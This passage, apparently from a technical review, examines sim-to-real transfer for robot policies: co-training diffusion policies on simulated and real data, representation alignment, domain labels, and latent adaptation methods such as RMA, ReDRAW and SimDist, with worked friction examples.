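Lei and colleagues study diffusion policies, which start from a random action and remove noise from it in steps. During training, the engineer adds noise to a demonstrated action, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy action and the encoded observation. When the policy runs, each step moves the action towards those that demonstrators chose in similar situations.

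For a network that fits its training data perfectly, they prove that each correction is a weighted average of two others, one learned from real data alone and one learned from simulated data alone. The weight of the real correction is

W_real = w · p_real(a, z) / ( w · p_real(a, z) + (1 − w) · p_sim(a, z) ),

where w is the mixing ratio, a is the noisy action and z is the code of the present observation. The term p_real is an average over the real examples, each with a code z_i and an action a_i:

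p_real(a, z) = average of p(a | a_i) · K(z, z_i).

The first factor is the probability that adding noise to a_i gives a. The second is a kernel that measures how similar the two codes are. The term p_sim is the same average over the simulated examples. A simulated example therefore affects the action only if its code is close enough to z.

Suppose there are 50 real and 3,000 simulated examples, and w is 0.1. Each real example then has a weight of 0.1/50 = 0.002, and each simulated one has a weight of 0.9/3,000 = 0.0003. The kernel is exp(−distance²/2). Sixty of the simulated examples show the current situation, and their codes lie at a distance D from z, where D is the distance between the domains. If the real data covers the situation, one real example has exactly the code z. If it doesn't, the nearest real example shows a different situation, and its code is 6 units from z. The table gives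 the probability that the policy's final action comes from a real example.

| Distance D | Situation in the real data | Situation missing from the real data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (overlapping) | 10% | about 0% |
| 3 (close but distinguishable) | 91% | about 0% |
| 10 (disjoint) | about 100% | about 100% |

When the simulated and real codes are disjoint, the policy does not use the simulated data. In the situation missing from the real data, it copies a real action from a different situation, even though 60 simulated examples cover the missing one.

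When the codes overlap completely, the simulated examples fill this gap, but they also outweigh the real example where one exists. This does no harm if both domains require the same action. But in the sliding block example, the policy would leave the block alone nine times in ten on the smooth real table and let it fall.

At a distance of 3, the policy mostly uses real actions where it has them and simulated actions elsewhere. This works because the distance between the domains is smaller than the distance between different situations. In situations missing from the real data, the policy can still make mistakes that come from the simulator's physics. Lei and colleagues call the middle case structured representation alignment.

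The proof covers the weighting but not the kernel, which represents how a trained network generalizes to similar codes. The formula therefore explains how the three cases could arise, but it cannot predict how close an actual policy's codes should be.

The mixing ratio also has a separate effect, which Lei and colleagues call importance reweighting. Suppose the codes match, a real example has the action 0, a simulated one has the action 1, and the noisy action is 0.3. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, being closer to 0 increases the real action's relative weight by a factor of only exp((0.7² − 0.3²)/2) ≈ 1.2. With w = 0.1, the mixing ratio increases it by a factor of 0.002/0.0003 ≈ 6.7. Once the noise has shrunk to 0.1, the factor from distance is almost 500 million, and the mixing ratio hardly matters. The mixing ratio therefore has its effect mainly in the early steps, before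 the policy has settled on one action.

### A toy problem with an adjustable gap

Lei and colleagues built a small problem in which they could set both the codes and the mixing ratio, so that they could separate the effects of the two. A four-layer diffusion network learned to map three-number codes to two-number actions. It trained on about 3,000 source examples and about 30 target examples, and the target examples covered only part of the possible codes. The codes of the two domains matched in two dimensions, and the researchers could adjust the distance between them in the third.

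With a large distance, the network memorised the few target examples and learned nothing useful from the source. With no distance, its outputs were scattered between the source and target actions. At an intermediate distance, it reproduced the target actions accurately, in some cases even where it had no target examples. There, it had learned how the target differed from the source and applied the same difference to new codes instead of copying the source actions. The weighting formula cannot do this, because it can only combine actions that occur in the data. The result suggests that a policy can sometimes correct simulated actions for reality, at least when the difference between the domains is as regular as in this problem.

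Alignment explained about 50% of the variation in the network's error, and the mixing ratio explained about 20%. When the codes overlapped or were disjoint, changing the mixing ratio had almost no effect. These percentages depend on the range of distances and ratios in the experiment, so they do not carry over to other problems. If all the distances had been nearly equal, for example, alignment could have explained little of the variation.

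### Alignment and success in robot policies

An engineer cannot directly set the distance between the codes when a robot policy learns its encoder and policy head together, so Lei and colleagues trained policies with eight mixing ratios from 0 to 1 and measured the Wasserstein distance between the domains for each. The tasks were fitting a nut onto a peg, hanging up a mug and putting a mug away in a drawer. The researchers ran each policy 200 times in simulation or 30 times on the physical arm.

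In most settings, policies with better-aligned codes succeeded more often, usually with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 but sometimes about 0.4. When only the physics differed between two simulators, the correlation could be negative, as the sliding block example would suggest.

These correlations do not show that alignment caused the success. The mixing ratio changes the distance between the codes, but it also changes how much the policy learns from each domain's actions. A policy trained with w = 0, for instance, has never seen a target action and may fail for that reason alone.

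Another limitation of the measurement is that Lei and colleagues normalised each domain's features separately before computing the distance. If this subtracts each domain's own average, the measure is unaffected by a constant offset between the domains, however large. Such an offset separated the domains in the toy problem, and it would let a classifier identify the domain from codes that look aligned by this measure.

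Lei and colleagues pushed the codes apart to test whether alignment matters in itself. They added a domain classifier, as in adversarial alignment, but left out the gradient reversal, so the encoder learned to produce codes that were easier to classify by domain. The two simulators differed in both appearance and physics, and w was 0.1.

| Task | Co-training | Codes pushed apart |
|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly | 85% | 79% |
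| Putting the mug away | 44% | 41.5% |
| Hanging the mug | 27% | 21.5% |
| Average | 52% | 47% |

Success fell on all three tasks, which agrees with the theory, but the drops were small. If each figure comes from 200 trials, chance alone would produce an average difference this large in about one in fifteen comparisons. The extra loss may also have reduced success somewhat by competing with the main training objective, regardless of its effect on the distance between the codes.

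The evidence that a policy has to recognise its domain is less direct. On two of the three tasks, policies did worse when only the physics differed than when both physics and appearance differed, even though the physics-only gap is smaller. Lei and colleagues suggest that the similar images made it harder for the policy to tell which physics applied. But their small classifier identified the domain almost perfectly from the codes in this setting too. Both can be true if the code contains a faint cue that a classifier can detect but the policy head makes little use of. Near-perfect classification therefore does not guarantee that a policy adapts its actions to the domain.

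A further test used adversarial alignment at three strengths and varied the mixing ratio at each. With no adversarial loss, better alignment went with higher success. With a weak loss, the relation was positive but weaker. With a loss ten times as strong, which removed much of the information about the domain, better alignment went with lower success. Across the three sets of policies, success first rises and then falls as the codes become more similar.

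### Removing visual differences with and without a physics gap

Wei and colleagues tested more directly whether a policy needs to recognise its domain. In their task, a robot arm uses a cylindrical tool and two cameras to push a T-shaped block to a target position. They trained diffusion policies on a mixture of human demonstrations from the physical robot and simulated demonstrations computed by a planner. With 10 real demonstrations, the policy trained on real data alone succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, while the best mixture succeeded in 14. With 50, the best mixture raised successes from 10 to 19 of 20. With 150, the policy trained on real data alone already succeeded every time.

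To control the differences between the domains, Wei and colleagues also replaced the real robot with a second simulator as the target. The source simulator used simplified physics that ignores momentum, while the target simulator used a full physics engine. Their images differed in lighting, colour, shadows and camera position. The policies learned from 50 target and 2,000 source demonstrations, and each was tested on up to 200 trials. Removing the physics difference, the visual difference, or both changed success as follows.

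| Physics in the two simulators | Effect of removing all visual differences |
|---|---|
| Different | Success fell |
| Same | Success rose |

When the simulators had different physics but matching images, adding a domain label restored the lost performance. The label only identifies the simulator, so the policy must have lost performance because it could no longer distinguish the simulators. Visual differences can evidently serve the same purpose as a label, but this is useful only when the physics differs.

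Reducing the physics gap helped more than preserving the visual gap. The policy did 15.5% better with matching physics than with simplified physics, while the loss from perfectly matched images was much smaller. For tasks such as pushing, Wei and colleagues therefore recommend making the simulator's physics as accurate as possible and leaving enough visual difference for the policy to tell the domains apart. They expect accurate physics to matter less when the robot holds objects firmly.

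Wei and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify the domain from the internal activations of four of their real-robot policies. Using the encoded observation, the classifiers were right 100% of the time, which is unsurprising because simulated and real images look different. Using the last layer before the action, they were still right 74% to 93% of the time. Wei and colleagues conclude that the policy keeps information about the domain because it needs it to choose actions. That is plausible, but the last layer would also reveal the domain whenever the actions in the two domains differ, and a human and a planner push a block in different ways even under the same physics.

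The policies behave like the middle case of the weighting formula. Wei and colleagues took a policy trained on 50 real and 500 simulated demonstrations and, for each action it chose, looked for the most similar training examples. On the real robot, most of these were real, with simulated ones in between, even though there was ten times as much simulated data. They infer that the policy relies on real data where it has some and on simulated data elsewhere. However, this result is partly due to the setup, because the comparison measures similarity with codes that differ between the domains, and w was 0.75, which already favours real data.

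Recognising the domain did not stop the policy from learning from simulation. In the tests with two simulators, the average error of the predicted target actions followed the rule

error ∝ (source demonstrations)^(−0.285) · (target demonstrations)^(−0.587).

Doubling the source data reduced the error by about 18%, and doubling the target data reduced it by about 33%. Adding simulated data eventually stopped raising the success rate, and only more target data raised the limit.

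### Domain labels and guidance

A domain label is usually a pair of numbers, (1, 0) for simulation and (0, 1) for reality, which the engineer appends to the code. The correct label is always known, so supplying it takes no extra computation when the policy runs. The encoder also no longer needs to preserve accidental cues such as shadows. But the label is a coarse estimate of the hidden context, because a rough real table and a smooth real table get the same label.

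Classifier-free guidance is a way to adjust how strongly such a label affects a diffusion policy. During training, the engineer sometimes replaces the label with a blank (Lei and colleagues do so 20% of the time), so the network also learns to predict actions without knowing the domain. When the policy runs, it combines the two predictions:

correction = (1 + λ) · (correction with label) − λ · (correction without label).

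With λ = 0, the policy uses the label as given. A positive λ exaggerates the difference the label makes, and a negative one moves the policy towards the average of both domains. Suppose the correction is 0.6 with the "real" label and 1.0 without a label. The policy then applies a correction of 0.2 if λ is 1, 0.6 if λ is 0, and 0.8 if λ is −0.5.

Wei and colleagues expected a positive λ to help, because good policies act differently in the two domains. It did not improve on ordinary co-training, but the plain label with λ = 0 did. Lei and colleagues tried values between −2 and 2 and found an improvement at −0.5. They argue that a negative value lets the policy, when it acts, use what it learned from simulation. Both results suggest that exaggerating the difference between the domains does not help.

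### Aligning everything except the label

Lei and colleagues combined alignment with domain labels in a method called CFG-ADDA, which appends a domain label to the code and uses an adversarial loss to align the rest. The encoder can then remove domain differences from its part of the code, while the policy head can still use the label to identify the domain.

A policy head that also receives the domain label can be right in both domains, even in the example by Zhao and colleagues where the codes are perfectly aligned but the correct answers are opposite. To learn this, the head needs some real examples with correct actions, which co-training provides but alignment using only unlabelled real data does not.

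The earlier Latent Unified State Representation (LUSR), which Xing, Nagata and colleagues introduced in 2021, divides the code into a shared part and a domain-specific part and passes only the shared part to the policy. This suits domains that differ only in appearance. CFG-ADDA keeps the domain information available, but only as a label.

Lei and colleagues compared the methods on the physical arm, running 30 trials for each combination of three tasks and three mixing ratios (0.016, 0.1 and 0.3). They report each method's best result per task, averaged over the tasks. Choosing the best ratio after the trials favours methods whose results vary a lot, so the table also gives each method's total across all nine combinations.

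| Method | Average of best results | All nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Co-training | 15.3 of 30 | 104 of 270 (39%) |
| With optimal transport | 14.3 of 30 | 105 of 270 (39%) |
| With adversarial alignment | 14.3 of 30 | 103 of 270 (38%) |
| With domain label | 15.3 of 30 | 109 of 270 (40%) |
| CFG-ADDA, λ = 0 | 18.7 of 30 | 141 of 270 (52%) |
| CFG-ADDA, λ = −0.5 | 21 of 30 | 147 of 270 (54%) |

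(Policies trained on real data alone succeeded in 25 of 90 trials, or 28%.)

Alignment and a label together raised the success rate by 14 to 16 percentage points, though neither made a noticeable difference alone. Changing λ from 0 to −0.5 added only six successes in 270 trials, so almost all of the benefit comes from using alignment and a label together. CFG-ADDA with λ = −0.5 beat ordinary co-training in eight of the nine combinations. A lead this consistent would arise by chance about once in thirty comparisons. The difference ranged from 13 more successes to 5 fewer, so the size of the benefit on another task is hard to predict.

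Optimal transport may work better than Lei and colleagues' result suggests, because they left out the step that selects similar simulated and real demonstrations for each batch. Cheng and colleagues had found that selecting demonstrations at random made their policy generalise poorly.

In simulation, the methods' results depended on the mixing ratio. At the three ratios used on the real arm, both alignment methods improved on ordinary co-training. At more extreme ratios they performed much worse, especially on the two mug tasks. Lei and colleagues suggest that when one domain dominates the training data, forcing the codes together makes the encoder discard features that the other domain needs. A label alone was more robust at extreme ratios, but its best results were lower. CFG-ADDA performed well across the whole range of ratios.

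### Choosing the mixing ratio

The mixing ratio, w, is the easiest way to change both how close the codes are and how much weight each domain's actions have. In simulated tests by Lei and colleagues, success was highest with w between 0.016 and 0.3 for three network designs, and the codes overlapped most in roughly the same range.

One proposed rule narrows the search for how much total weight to give the real demonstrations. With N real and M simulated demonstrations, the lower limit is the natural ratio, N/(N + M), at which every demonstration counts equally. If there are more than five times as many simulated demonstrations as real ones, the upper limit is √(N/M). With 50 real and 3,000 simulated demonstrations, the range is 0.016 to 0.13, and at the upper limit a real demonstration counts about nine times as much as a simulated one. Tests with three other combinations of dataset sizes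 supported the rule.

The rule does not fit every result. For the humanoid robot of Maddukuri and colleagues, it gives a range of 0.02 to 0.14 for w, but their best policy used w = 0.01. The rule also calls for higher values when the gap between the domains is large, but Wei, Agarwal and colleagues' project page, *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining for Diffusion Policies*, reports no clear relation between the size of the gap and the best ratio. The rule is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the search should also include values outside its range.

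Wei and colleagues found that performance depended strongly on w with 10 real demonstrations, but less so once they added more simulated ones. Success changed most sharply near w = 0, where it collapsed, so even a small share of real data made a large difference.

Training on simulated data first and real data afterwards works less well than mixing them, which is called co-training. Lei and colleagues found that training in sequence gave 77% success at nut assembly, compared with 92.5% for co-training, and 21.5% at putting a mug away, compared with 49.5%. The difference was small for hanging the mug. Wei and colleagues also found that policies did better when trained on mixed data.

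### Does alignment emerge with scale?

Large robot models learn from many tasks, scenes and robots before an engineer adapts them to a particular job. This training may align codes without a special loss, because features that work across many data sources are more useful to the model than features that work for only one. Lei and colleagues point to *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), in which alignment appears as the amount of pretraining data grows. That work compares recordings of people with recordings of robots, so it does not establish whether simulated and real codes behave the same way, although both cases involve large visual differences and different physical limits.

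Results with a pretrained model and simulated data are encouraging but provide little evidence about the codes. *HyperSim* trained two policies to move an object from a deep bin to a neighbouring one: ACT, a comparatively small policy, and π0, a vision-language-action model pretrained on data from many robots. After co-training with simulated data and a few real demonstrations, ACT succeeded in 80% of trials and π0 in 95%. With 20 trials each, the difference is three successes, which could easily be chance. Without any real demonstrations of the task, π0 reached 75%.

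*HyperSim* attributes part of this success to co-training, which it says forces the policy to learn features that do not depend on the domain. Results from smaller policies suggest otherwise, since classifiers used by Wei and colleagues and by Lei and colleagues could still identify the domain almost perfectly from the policies' codes after co-training. A larger model could succeed whether it has aligned its codes, kept a cue to the domain, or done both, so a high success rate cannot show which of these happened.

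## Can the missing context be inferred from a little real data?

A little real data can often reveal the missing context if the hidden factor has already affected the robot's motion and the simulator covered something like it. Two recent methods, ReDRAW and SimDist, improved the behaviour of physical robots using 15 to 30 minutes of recordings and no real rewards. Both adjust a latent dynamics model to account for the difference between simulation and reality, without removing that difference. Other methods estimate a code for the physics from the robot's latest movements and give it to the policy. None of these methods changes how the robot encodes its observations, so they cannot correct a difference in appearance between simulated and real observations, and they may treat it as a change in physics.

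### Friction from one deceleration

For the sliding block, one earlier speed reading is enough to tell the two tables apart. If the block slows from 1.10 to 1.00 m/s in a tenth of a second, its deceleration is about 1.0 m/s², so

μ = 1.0 / 9.81 ≈ 0.10.

The block would slide 0.51 m before stopping, but the edge is 0.3 m away, so the arm should catch the block. The extra reading therefore removes the loss that Han and Feng derived for policies that receive only the present state.

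Noise makes the decision harder. With the measurement errors from the earlier example, the estimate of μ has a standard deviation of about 0.07. If all friction values are equally likely beforehand, an estimate of 0.22 means a 24% chance that the true value is below 0.17, where the block falls. The arm should catch the block whenever the chance of a fall exceeds 10%, because the penalty for a fall is ten times that for a catch. If the two readings are 0.3 seconds apart, the same estimate means only a 2% chance of a fall, and the arm can stay where it is. But waiting longer leaves less time to catch the block, which reaches the edge of the smooth table after 0.37 seconds.

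### A code estimated from recent movements

Many hidden factors affect how a walking robot moves, and no simple formula recovers them from its motion. In *Preparing for the Unknown*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a network to estimate physical parameters from recent states and actions. They gave these estimates to a policy that had learned in simulation to use them.

Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), which Kumar, Fu and colleagues introduced for legged robots in 2021, replaces the parameters with a learned context code. Training has two stages, both in simulation. In the first, a network compresses the simulator's true values for factors such as friction and load into a short code, and the policy learns to walk with this code as an extra input. In the second, another network learns to reproduce the code from the last k states and actions:

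ê_t = h(s_(t−k), a_(t−k), …, s_(t−1), a_(t−1)).

The true values are unavailable on the real robot, so the policy uses the estimate ê_t. The networks stay fixed after training, but the estimate changes as the robot moves from one surface to another. The code also does not have to separate factors that require the same response. For example, a heavier load and weaker motors may both require stronger commands, and a short history may not show which one is present.

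In *Latent Adaptation of Foundation Policies for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Da, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026) mention later versions of RMA for two-legged robots, robot hands and arms, but object that each handles only the task it was trained for and needs extensive training.

### Caution while the estimate is uncertain

RMA gives the policy a single estimate, however weak the evidence for it. Han and Feng estimate a probability distribution over context codes instead. Their encoder turns each transition (a state, an action, the next state, a reward and a safety cost) into a normal distribution, then multiplies these distributions. For one number in the code, where transition i suggests the mean m_i with standard deviation σ_i, the result has

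1/σ² = Σ 1/σ_i²  and  m = σ² · Σ m_i/σ_i².

Four transitions that each determine the friction to within 0.07 together determine it to within 0.035.

Old transitions count as much as new ones in this product. After 100 transitions on a table with μ = 0.5, then 10 equally precise ones on a table with μ = 0.1, the estimate of μ is still 0.46. Han and Feng assume that the environment stays fixed once the robot is in use, and leave sudden changes, such as a dry road turning icy, to future work. A method that uses only recent transitions, like RMA, adapts faster but has less data to average out noise.

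The method also adjusts how cautious the policy is through a risk level η. At η = 0, the policy uses the average predicted penalty over all possible outcomes, and at η = 0.9, it uses the average over the worst tenth. If leaving the block alone carries a 5% chance of a fall, its average penalty over all outcomes is 0.5 points, which is less than the penalty for a catch. In the worst tenth of outcomes, half are falls, so the average is 5 points and the arm should catch the block. The policy starts with a high η and lowers it as transitions accumulate.

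The theory behind this limits the expected cost to

d + L · ε(N),

where d is the allowed cost, ε(N) is the average error in the context code after N transitions, and L is the most that the cost can change per unit of error. The policy stays within d if its caution saves at least L · ε(N). However, the theorem promises a suitable risk level only once N is large enough, so it gives no guarantee for the first moments of use, when the estimate is worst. It also assumes that reality lies within the range of the simulated worlds, and the engineer has to determine ε, L and the savings in simulation.

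Han and Feng trained policies in 2,048 simulated environments and tested them in 64 new simulated ones. In one task, a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with an allowed cost of 10.

| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on varied simulators, no context code | 83.2 | 35.9 |
| With context code | 54.2 | 10.1 |
| With context code and adjustable caution | 49.6 | 8.9 |
| SPiDR, trained with a pessimistic estimate of safety | 43.4 | 11.2 |

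Most of the reduction in cost comes from the context code, but the reward also falls by about a third. Adjusting the level of caution brings the average cost just below the limit.

The tests also went beyond the range that the theory assumes. In a second task, an automated car smoothed stop-and-go traffic. Training multiplied the standard braking force by 0.5 to 1.0, and the test multiplied it by 0.2 to 0.5, so the test cars had weaker brakes. The average cost was 16.8, below the limit of 20. This is encouraging, but the test varied the same few parameters in the same physics engine, and a real car may differ in ways that no parameter describes.

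### Choosing different skills

Found-adapt, the method of Da and colleagues, leaves the policy unchanged and corrects the code that specifies its task. The policy learns many skills from simulated recordings without rewards. An encoder φ maps states to vectors so that the distance between two vectors approximates the time needed to get from one state to the other. A task code z is a direction in this vector space, and the policy learns to move in that direction. For a new task, the engineer looks for the z whose inner product with each movement, φ(s′) − φ(s), best matches the reward for that movement.

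A dynamics gap changes the movements, so the code found in simulation no longer fits. Found-adapt therefore first minimises the error over both domains,

‖Φ_sim z − r_sim‖² + λ · ‖Φ_tar z − r_tar‖²,

where each row of Φ is one movement, r contains the rewards, and a λ greater than 1 gives more weight to the target data. Another network, trained on 12 variations of the simulator's physics, summarises the target states in 64 numbers. A small adapter network then uses this summary to refine z until it fits the target rewards better. Finally, the method rescales z to a fixed length.

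The adaptation takes about six seconds, but the target data comes from 5,000 rounds of interaction and must include rewards. All the targets were modified simulators. The table gives the average return of a simulated walker under stronger gravity.

| Task and gravity | Original policy | Found-adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Standing, 15 m/s² | 494 | 563 |
| Walking, 15 m/s² | 319 | 472 |
| Standing, 44 m/s² | 64 | 72 |
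| Walking, 44 m/s² | 33 | 43 |

Under normal gravity, the policy earned 888 for standing and 765 for walking. Found-adapt therefore recovered about a third of the loss in walking at 15 m/s², but almost nothing at 44 m/s². One likely reason is that the task code can only choose among skills learned under normal gravity, which might not include any that can support a body more than four times as heavy.

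The fixed length of z also hides some changes. If new physics halved every movement in the code space but left the pattern of rewards the same, the best z would change only in length, and rescaling it to the fixed length would return the original code.

### A correction added to the simulated dynamics

Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, correct the model in which the policy learns. Their method, ReDRAW, first trains an encoder, a latent dynamics model and a reward model in simulation and freezes all three. The dynamics model gives each possible value of the next code a score u, and a small new network adds a correction e. In simplified form,

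P_real(next code | z, a) = softmax( u(z, a) + e(z, a) ),

where softmax turns scores into probabilities in proportion to their exponentials.

Suppose the next code can only mean "stops" or "falls", with simulated scores of 2.9 and 0. The model then predicts that 95% of blocks stop. If 90% of real blocks fall, the network can learn to add −5.1 to the score for "stops", which lowers its probability to 10%. The network learns from the difference between the predicted code and the code of the observation that actually followed. The policy then learns inside the corrected model, and the reward model from simulation supplies the rewards.

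Lanier and colleagues changed the physics of four simulated tasks by adding wind or an external torque, or by reversing the controls. With 40,000 recorded steps from each changed task, ReDRAW kept its high returns through three million training updates, while methods that retrained the existing dynamics model eventually overfitted. A network of the same size that replaced the simulated predictions, instead of adding to them, also did worse. However, the recordings came from a policy that was already expert at the changed task. Recordings of random actions were enough only in some cases, and with 10,000 expert steps ReDRAW could overfit too.

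The method did not need such an expert policy on a physical robot. Lanier and colleagues used a small wheeled lane-following robot and a simulator built from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the real track. They recorded about 17 minutes of a person driving, partly well and partly with random but safe actions. Without the correction, the policy completed laps but strayed far from the centre of the lane. The correction kept the robot close to the centre and significantly increased its reward. When they reversed the robot's controls, ReDRAW was the only method that completed any laps. Reversing the controls is a large but regular change, and Lanier and colleagues suspect that small amounts of data suffice only for simple changes.

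ReDRAW assumes that each observation contains everything needed to predict the next one, so it adds measured velocities to the camera images. Because of this assumption, it learns one correction for one target world and could not represent both a smooth and a rough table at once.

### A history code and retrained dynamics together

Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Distillation*, give the dynamics model a code for the recent history as well as one for the present observation. In their method, SimDist, the robot plans with this model and scores each candidate action sequence by

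r_t + γ · r_(t+1) + … + γ^(T−1) · r_(t+T−1) + γ^T · v_(t+T),

where r is the predicted reward, v is the predicted value of the last situation, and T is the number of steps planned. On the real robot, only the dynamics model continues to learn, by predicting the codes that the frozen encoder gives to later observations. The value estimates do not have to be exact as long as they rank situations correctly, for example by preferring a peg near its hole to one that has fallen on the table.

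Levy and colleagues tested SimDist on inserting a peg and screwing in a table leg with a robot arm, and on walking over Teflon-covered slopes and memory foam with a four-legged robot. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, SimDist typically scored about twice as high as the best competing method. The comparison used 20 trials per manipulation task and 15 per walking task.

A history code can miss some of the context, as it did on the Teflon slope. Before retraining, the model received the recent history but still predicted that the robot's foot would hold, and the foot slipped. After retraining, it predicted the slip, and its average error on a held-out recording fell from 0.076 to 0.019. The real contact was probably more slippery than any in the simulator, which had used friction coefficients from 0.2 to 1.2 and did not include the foam.

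Broad simulated experience was essential. Levy and colleagues added mistakes to the simulated recordings so that the model would also learn what failure looks like. In a simulated test of peg insertion, the planner succeeded 90% of the time with these mixed recordings and 10% with the same amount of expert data alone.

When Levy and colleagues also trained the encoder on the real data, performance collapsed completely. The encoder's new codes no longer resembled those the frozen reward and value models had been trained on. Adapting the encoder can thus create a new, harmful latent shift. Freezing the reward and value models also limits improvement, because progress stops once the value model can no longer distinguish good real attempts from better ones.

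### What each method can repair

| Method | Stays frozen | Changes with target data | Target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMA | Policy and context estimator | Context code | Recent states and actions |
| Han and Feng | Policy and context encoder | Context code and risk level | Transitions with rewards and costs |
| Found-adapt | Encoder and policy | Task code | 5,000 rounds with rewards |
| ReDRAW | Encoder, reward model and simulated dynamics | Added correction, then the policy | About 17 minutes, no rewards |
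| SimDist | Encoder, history encoder, reward and value models | Latent dynamics | 15 to 30 minutes, no rewards |

All five address the dynamics gap. Methods that change only a code can select a response the policy has already learned, while ReDRAW and SimDist can also find new behaviour by training or planning in a corrected model. Rizzardo and colleagues instead froze the dynamics and retrained the encoder, which suits an appearance gap. In each case, the engineer assumes the frozen part is still right.

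Codes and actions alone may not show which part is wrong. In the earlier controller example, an action a changes the simulated code by a. Suppose it changes the real code by −a. An encoder that reverses positions and motors that run backwards would produce the same recordings. If the encoder is at fault, a dynamics model corrected on these recordings represents the error as reversed motors and still predicts every code perfectly. This does no harm if the target is at position 0. If the target is at 1, the frozen reward model gives the highest reward to code 1, which the encoder produces when the robot is at position −1.

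A constant offset in the codes also remains, because neither the correction nor the dynamics loss of Yoneda and colleagues can detect it. One measured position would reveal either error. Lanier and colleagues dealt with appearance separately, by varying the simulated camera's position and the colours and lighting of the training images. Their results depend on this having worked.

The same confusion can affect context estimates. Suppose the block slows from 1.10 to 1.00 m/s, but lens distortion makes the second speed look like 0.90 m/s. The estimate of μ doubles to 0.20, and the predicted stopping distance is 0.20 m, so the arm leaves the block alone and the block falls.

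### When the data does not reveal the context

A robot arm can't infer the friction between a block and a smooth table while the block is at rest, so it must push the block. Even when a robot moves, it may learn only a limit on the friction. If its foot presses down with 50 newtons and pushes sideways with 10 without slipping, the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.2, but it could be 0.25 or 0.8. The robot learns the exact value only by pushing hard enough to slip.

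A cautious robot can therefore fail to learn what it needs to know to act less cautiously. Han and Feng report that the SPiDR policy sometimes stopped completely to avoid costs. Their own method lowers its risk level according to the number of transitions, so transitions recorded at rest count as much as informative ones. An engineer could instead tie the risk level to the remaining uncertainty in the context code, or plan a safe test movement before the task begins.

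A context outside the training range can produce a confident but wrong estimate. Suppose an estimator trained only on simulated tables with μ between 0.2 and 1.2 returns 0.2 for a real table with μ = 0.1. Based on that estimate, the block should stop after 0.25 m, just short of the edge, so the arm doesn't intervene and the block falls. A network may extrapolate correctly, but its training does not ensure that it will.

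The robot can sometimes detect this error by comparing the motion predicted from its estimate with the block's actual motion. With μ = 0.2, the block should lose about 0.20 m/s in a tenth of a second, but it loses only 0.10 m/s. If such a mismatch persists, the context code cannot explain the motion, and the engineer has to widen the simulated range or correct the dynamics model.
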